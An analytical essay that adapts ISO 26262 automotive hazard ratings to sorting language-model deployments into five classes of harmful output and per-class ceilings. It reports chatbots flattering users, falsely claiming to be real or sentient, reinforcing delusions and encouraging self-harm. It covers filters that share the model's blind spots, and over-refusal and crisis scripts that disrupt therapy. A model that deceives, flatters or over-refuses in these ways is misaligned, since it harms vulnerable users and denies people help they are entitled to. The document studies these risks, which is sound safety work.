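The car industry has an established way to account for the situation. Under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems, engineers rate *hazardous events* instead of devices. A hazardous event is a particular failure in a particular driving situation, such as the headlights going out on a dark, winding road. According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, engineers rate each event for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether people can avoid the injury).

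The three ratings determine how much safety work the event requires, from level A, the least, to level D, the most. Events below A are rated QM, for "quality management", which means normal good engineering is enough. In Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, a speed display stuck at zero could be QM, because the driver will notice and can drive carefully. Brakes that fail at high speed could be D. By the same reasoning, a display that reads slightly too low might deserve a stricter rating than one stuck at zero, because the driver would trust it.

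Severity runs from 0 to 3, exposure from 0 to 4, and controllability from 0 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control. The standard combines them in a table that gives the same result as adding them up. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM, and a zero on any scale means no safety level is needed. The ratings below, for a car's entertainment system, are invented for illustration.

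| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The music stops on a motorway | 0 | 4 | 0 | No safety level |
| The screen flashes brightly on a fast road at night | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8, so B |
| A film covers a warning that the brakes are failing | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7, so A |

A car entertainment system that only plays music through the speakers needs no safety measures. Once it has a bright screen in front of the driver, it can distract the driver and cause a crash. If the same screen also shows brake warnings, a fault in the film player can hide a warning. The system's purpose is still entertainment, but it now needs safety work or a different design. Moving the brake warnings to a separate display would remove the second risk.

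Developers can apply much of this to language models. They can rate a reply together with the situation in which someone receives it, so that an invitation to New York is rated differently for a sceptical reporter and for a confused man of 76. They can estimate exposure by counting the conversations in which people confide in the model. They can also remove some hazardous events by design, as Pak'nSave could have done by replacing its text box with a menu of foods.

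Controllability is harder to carry over from cars to chatbots. Drivers are mostly adults who have passed a test, while a chatbot's users include children and people who have lost touch with reality. Unlike a failing brake, a chatbot can also talk users out of precautions such as telling a parent.

The standard is also limited to hazards from malfunctions and does not cover a system's normal performance, according to the standards body BSI. ChatGPT flattered its users in April 2025 because its training had rewarded that behaviour, not because a component had broken. A later car standard, ISO 21448, addresses systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. That is closer to the problem, but the standard was still written for systems with a defined driving task.

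The biggest difference is that engineers can break a car down into parts. For level D, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of the parts. If a warning light and a warning sound each fail on one trip in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one trip in 100 million.

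A language model has no separate part that handles conversations about suicide or matches, so nobody can look up that part's failure rate. Developers can add a filter, but they can't assume that it fails independently of the model. If each misses one dangerous conversation in 100 and their failures are independent, one in 10,000 will get past both. But if long, affectionate conversations cause both to fail, the true figure could be close to one in 100.

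## Sorting deployments by the outputs they cannot tolerate

Car engineers rate a failure together with the situation in which it happens. A developer can sort AI deployments in a similar way, by the worst outputs their actual users could receive. This scheme is a new proposal that draws on the cases and on older work in safety engineering. Nobody has yet tried it on a product before launch.

Sorting deployments by the outputs they cannot tolerate would replace schemes that sort products or tasks by kind. Acharya grouped products by how well they tolerate varied answers. Thoughtworks' *We need to treat AI hallucinations as a feature, not a bug* weighs the impact of a wrong answer against its probability, and puts poems and brainstorming among the low-impact tasks whose results people can use without checking. That advice is sensible for someone writing a poem, but neither scheme covers outputs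 that do harm without being wrong, such as accurate instructions for making a poison.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) is the closest forerunner. Khlaaf proposed that developers define the conditions in which an AI system should work, as makers of self-driving cars do, and then look for hazards within those conditions, separately for each use. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf also argued that a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be unsafe, which describes Big sis Billie well. Khlaaf did not settle how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard.

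Two later papers suggest what to sort by. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing models for unfair bias, ranks uses partly by whether the harm is easy to correct and whether it comes at once or builds up. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) separates the kind of harm from its severity. For example, a privacy failure may be an unsent draft or an irreversible disclosure. The classes below therefore depend on how an output does harm, not on its topic.

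### Five classes of output

1. *Inherently harmful* outputs do serious harm as soon as they exist or reach someone. Sexual images of real children are the clearest example, and explicit sexual talk with a child also belongs here.
2. *Life-threatening* outputs can contribute to a death or serious injury. Examples are encouragement of suicide, reassurance about a planned killing and a recipe for a toxic gas.
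3. *Cumulative* outputs do harm through repetition, such as months of agreement with a delusion. Each reply may be harmless, so developers should count harmful relationships between users and chatbots instead of harmful replies.
4. *Deceptive* outputs are false about something the user relies on and can't check, such as whether the chatbot is human or a therapist. The falsehood need not be deliberate.
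5. *Recoverable* outputs are embarrassing or costly, but an apology, a correction or a refund can put things right.

One output can belong to several classes, in which case the strictest limit applies. Big sis Billie's claim to be real was deceptive, and it was also life-threatening to a frail and confused man when combined with an address in New York.

The reasoning behind the low-stakes label is that enough good outputs can make up for the bad ones, which is true only if the bad ones are recoverable. A deployment is therefore low-stakes if every bad output its users could receive is recoverable, or if the expected number of unrecoverable ones stays below a limit set in advance.

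Cumulative outputs need their own class because a count of bad replies, or even of bad conversations, doesn't show how many people they harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of the conversations, for example because Claude confirmed a belief in a government plot. At that rate, a product with a million conversations a day would have 760 like this. They could involve 760 people once each, or a much smaller group who come back many times a day and are probably in more danger. For privacy reasons, the researchers looked only at single conversations, so they couldn't tell which was the case.

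The deceptive class does not cover all fiction. A character who claims to be a pirate does not deceive users who know they are playing a game. But if a character says "I'm a doctor", one user might ignore chest pain because of it, even if another takes it as a line in a play, so a developer has to consider who might rely on the claim.

Deception may also contribute to cumulative harm. In the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, Moore and colleagues found that 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Such messages were much more common in longer conversations, but the logs can't show whether the claims kept people talking or long conversations produced the claims.

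### How to sort a deployment

Suppose a company wants to add a talking pirate to an online game. A language model will write the pirate's lines, and players can type anything to him.

The company should start by listing the people who will actually use the pirate and what they will use him for. Some children will play the game even if it is meant for adults. Most players will want jokes and directions to the treasure, but some will tell the pirate about being bullied. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24 per cent of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. A company that has already launched its game can check the list against real conversations.

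Next, the company works out which classes of output are reachable. The pirate produces only text, so he can't make abuse images, but he could talk about sex with a child. The company should assume a class is reachable unless the design rules it out or strong evidence shows such outputs are rare enough.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) shows that a chatbot's failure rate can depend heavily on the user's behaviour and on what the model knows about the user. It tested 18 chatbots in conversations about adolescents' mental health. When the teenager turned down help from other people, the rate at which the chatbots failed to address the teenager's reliance on AI rose by 17.6 percentage points. With an added instruction to take account of teenage users, it rose by only 1.6 points. The same instruction was much less effective at preventing diagnosis. Even with it, the chatbots crossed the limit on diagnosing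 mental health conditions in 60 per cent of the relevant cases, and more often when the teenager argued.

For each reachable class, the company asks whether anyone could undo the harm, who could stop it beforehand, and how soon the company would find out. If the pirate swears, players will post the clip within minutes, and the company will have to do little more than apologize. If he encourages a child to self-harm, nobody can undo the result, there may be no parent in the room to step in, and the company may never hear about it. The company therefore can't plan to learn from these mistakes as it can with swearing.

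The company can now set a ceiling for each class and decide what evidence would show that the pirate stays below it. It should do both before testing, or it will be tempted to choose a ceiling that the results already meet.

| Class | What to count | Form of the ceiling | Evidence needed before a full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently harmful | Outputs | A number a year, as near to none as possible | A design that can't produce them, or very large tests that include deliberate misuse |
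| Life-threatening | Outputs | A number a year | Many long conversations with simulated users in crisis |
| Cumulative | Relationships | A number of users a year | Long simulated relationships, then a small release that follows real users |
| Deceptive | Sincere questions | A share that get a false answer | The same questions in many wordings, early and late in conversations |
| Recoverable | Total cost | An average per conversation | Ordinary testing, followed by complaints |

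For inherently harmful and life-threatening outputs, a limit on the number per year is better than a fixed rate because the rate it permits falls as the product grows.

The company should repeat its tests for every new version. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. In 99.7 per cent of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply. After that, the least persistent chatbot almost always gave up at the first refusal, while the most persistent nearly always continued through all ten. For all five chatbots tested in both an older and a newer version, the newer one gave up sooner.

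Giving up sooner is not necessarily a failure, however. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated their recommendation, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Nepal and colleagues say nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. A company has to define failure before it can count failures, and there isn't yet enough research to do that here.

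### The cases, sorted

| Product | Classes of its reported outputs | A limit that would reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Inherently harmful, life-threatening, cumulative and deceptive, mostly according to lawsuits | Reliable age checks, though these don't protect vulnerable adults |
| Replika (Chail) | Life-threatening and cumulative | Dropping the role-play when a user describes a plan to hurt someone |
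| Big sis Billie | Deceptive, and life-threatening to a frail user | A ban on claiming to be real and on inviting users to meet |
| ChatGPT | Life-threatening (alleged), cumulative and recoverable | Hard to find one that leaves it a general assistant |
| AI Dungeon | Inherently harmful if a story sexualises a real child or reaches a young player; otherwise disputed | Sexual stories only for adults, and never about real people |
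| Grok | Inherently harmful | No editing of photographs of people |
| Kumma | Inherently harmful and life-threatening, if a child had been the listener | Answers from a list that people have checked |
| Meal planner | Life-threatening | A menu of foods |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Deceptive, though money repaired the harm | Showing the airline's actual policy beside the answer |
| Darth Vader | Recoverable, but his replies to a child in distress are unknown | Prewritten lines for anything outside the game |
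| DPD's chatbot | Recoverable | Passing everything except parcel questions to staff |
| Car dealer's chatbot | Recoverable | Already in place: it could not complete a sale |

Based on their reported outputs, only the last three could be low-stakes, and Darth Vader would need more testing before it could be considered so. The products sold as entertainment appear in all five classes.

The table can't show that the scheme works, because the classes were drawn from these same cases and were bound to fit them. A fair test would be to sort new products before launch and check a few years later whether those in the worse classes had done more harm.

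### A ceiling of one output a year

Suppose the pirate has a million conversations a day, and the company decides to accept no more than one life-threatening output a year. The highest acceptable failure rate is then

1 / (365 × 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0000000027,

or 2.7 in a billion. By the rule of three, the company would need about 1.1 billion conversations without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence. That is as many as the pirate would have with real players in three years.

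Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

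Chatbots are easier to test because software can simulate the users, and the company can limit the simulations to players in crisis. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, and life-threatening outputs occur only in those conversations, about 1.1 million tests without such an output would be enough, and a large company could run that many.

But the result would be only as good as the simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on 20 years of this debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, which made other doubts more important, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and its verdicts. One such doubt for the pirate is whether the model that judges his replies recognises the dangerous ones. If it catches only half of them, 1.1 million tests in which it flags nothing support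 a ceiling of two dangerous replies a year instead of one.

A filter looks like a cheaper solution. If the model writes a life-threatening reply in one conversation in a million, there will be 365 a year. If a filter misses one such reply in 1,000, the expected number that reaches players is

365 × 0.001 ≈ 0.4

a year, which is below the ceiling, but only if the model and the filter fail independently.

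The two don't have to share many blind spots to break the ceiling. Suppose 1 per cent of the model's failures occur in long, affectionate conversations, where the filter misses half of them, and it still misses only one in 1,000 of the rest. The expected number is then

365 × (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 2.2

a year, although the filter catches more than 99 per cent of the dangerous replies.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were exam questions, so the result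 only suggests that a filter built on one model might miss another model's dangerous replies.

Adding more safeguards has the same weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concludes that they share many weaknesses.

The company could try to measure how often the filter misses the model's real failures. To let through fewer than one failure a year, the filter must miss fewer than one in 365. Showing this would require the filter to catch all of about 1,100 real failures. A model that fails once in a million conversations needs about 1.1 billion conversations to produce that many, so the company still faces the testing problem it started with.

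Butler and Finelli describe the same problem for aircraft that run several versions of a program. If the whole system must almost never fail, the versions must almost never fail together, and engineers can't show this with any less testing. Developers can now produce failures much faster by using a deliberately less safe copy of the model, as Angell and colleagues do, but those failures may differ from the ones real players would encounter.

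When nobody can show that a system meets its requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three choices: the company can release it with limited confidence, not release it, or adopt a looser requirement. They think loosening the requirement should be an open social and political decision about acceptable risk. They also recommend designs that make evidence easier to collect.

For example, writers could prepare 2,000 lines and let the model only choose among them. People can read that many in a day or two. They would need to consider context as well as wording, since "Do it, matey!" is harmless when a player wants to open a chest and terrible when a child has just mentioned suicide. They can delete a line like that in advance, which isn't possible when the model writes its own sentences.

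The company could also limit the number of users. If it lets the pirate speak freely in only 1,000 conversations a day, all with adults, the same yearly ceiling allows a failure rate of 2.7 in a million, a thousand times higher than before. The company would then need about 1.1 million ordinary tests, or about 1,100 if it simulates only players in crisis. It can raise the number of conversations as its evidence improves. Everyone else would get the less entertaining prewritten lines.

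### If one model can produce anything

A language model with an open text box can in principle produce text in every class. DPD's chatbot, for example, could have said something dangerous to a suicidal customer. The scheme can still distinguish between chatbots, because such situations arise more often in some products than in others. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for distorting users' beliefs, values or actions in about 8 per cent of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

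Suppose a parcel company's chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day, one in 100,000 of them is with somebody in crisis, and the chatbot handles one crisis in ten badly. The expected number of bad replies is

365,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.4

a year. The chatbot is unreliable in a crisis, but it meets a ceiling of one a year because almost nobody in a crisis talks to it. A companion with the same model and a million users would fail badly.

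This reply depends on guesses about use, and use can change quickly, as it did with ChatGPT. It is also much less helpful for a general assistant. Khlaaf recommends a separate assessment for each use, and notes that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. But a complete list of ChatGPT's uses would be very long and include all five classes. For such a product, evaluators can use the scheme to set ceilings and require evidence, but not to identify a safe category.

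### The cost of refusing

A company that fears dangerous outputs may make its model refuse too much. Users then lose benefits such as the short-term relief from loneliness that experiments with AI companions have found.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found that individual models refused between 0.26 and 40.7 per cent of harmless requests. One of the cautious models, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who said only that they were proud to be Jewish.

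| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). A model that refuses a lot is therefore not necessarily safe, and Qwen's results show that a model can do well on both measures. But comparing models doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter or more lenient.

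*EmoRSS* (2026) comes closer to answering that. It describes a method that reduces refusals of harmless requests phrased in emotional language. Harmful answers did not increase in one model, but in the other they rose from 0.52 to 2.08 per cent of harmful requests. That would fit a rise from one harmful answer to four among 192 requests, so chance might explain the increase.

Caution can also interfere with treatment. In prolonged exposure therapy, patients deliberately return to a traumatic memory until it becomes easier to bear. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from this therapy. The models tended to calm the patient down or offer crisis numbers in the middle of the exercise, which defeats its purpose. They were almost perfect at acknowledging feelings, but in the most severe scenarios three of the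 four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. The scores came from other language models, and most companion chatbots don't offer this therapy, but the study is a good reason not to treat a crisis number as harmless in every conversation.

Outside therapy, opinions differ on how a chatbot should treat someone in distress. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can make a distressed person feel rejected and leave them alone. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026), several of whose authors have worked for Microsoft, says chatbots miss an opportunity when they refuse to engage with people in crisis to avoid liability. The mental health professionals in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) generally supported referring people to human care because they found a model's output too unpredictable for a crisis,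 though they recognised the trade-offs. One user said that ChatGPT had, in hindsight, been right to tell them to seek help.

The scheme can account for this by treating refusals as outputs. A refusal to tell a pirate joke is recoverable, but one that leaves a suicidal person with nobody to talk to may be life-threatening and should count towards the same ceiling as a dangerous answer. This gives the company a reason to write a good response to a crisis instead of ending the conversation.

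If the pirate's filter wrongly stops 1 per cent of conversations, it will interrupt 3.65 million a year to catch about 365 dangerous replies, or 10,000 interruptions for each reply caught. If one interruption in 100,000 seriously harmed somebody, the filter would harm about 37 people a year. It would still be worthwhile if more than about one in ten of the dangerous replies would have led to equally serious harm. Nobody has measured either proportion, so for now a company using the scheme would know to count both kinds of harm but not where to set the filter.

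### Adults who accept the risk

Adults are free to drink, climb mountains and spend their evenings with an AI companion that always agrees with them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. This could mean that short-term approval is a bad guide to people's interests, though the researchers accept that it could also reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

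The freedom to take risks does not cover everything in the five classes. The women in Grok's pictures had not accepted any risk, and neither had the Queen. Children can't accept risk on the same terms as adults. A person can't make an informed choice about a companion that claims to be human, so deceptive outputs weaken the consent this objection relies on.

The case for letting users choose is strongest when the harm is cumulative and the user is an adult who understands the product. A company could let such users choose a more agreeable companion, tell them plainly about the risk, and ask again every few months. But someone who is slowly losing touch with reality may confirm the choice every time, as Chail probably would have. In Sharma and colleagues' data, some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later expressed regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me".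 Others presumably had no regrets. The scheme provides no good way to tell these people apart in advance, so any rule strict enough to protect the first group will also restrict the second.

### Who sets the ceilings

The ceiling of one life-threatening output a year is arbitrary, and a different number would change every result that follows from it. Khlaaf warns that a tolerable level of risk is hard to determine for AI systems because their failures are new and difficult to quantify.

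Companies may not want to make this decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for not defining "severe harm" in an argument that one of its systems was safe. The reviewers expected something like the specific patient outcomes in a medical safety case. They also quote the company's view, from another paper, that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society.

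That position is reasonable, but a company that launches a product has in effect already decided what risk to accept. Meta's staff privately decided that romantic talk with children was acceptable, and the rule lasted until reporters saw it. It would be better if legislators named the outputs in the worst classes, as New York has begun to do for minors, and companies published their ceilings and the evidence behind them. Outsiders could then object before anyone was harmed.

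Companies have a reason to resist publishing a ceiling: one life-threatening output a year would look terrible in a headline, even if a competitor with no ceiling produced a hundred. Governments could remove that disadvantage by requiring every company to publish a ceiling. They would still disagree about how to classify some outputs, such as private sexual fiction about imaginary children, and a company that serves many countries with one model would have to follow the strictest country's rules or build different versions.
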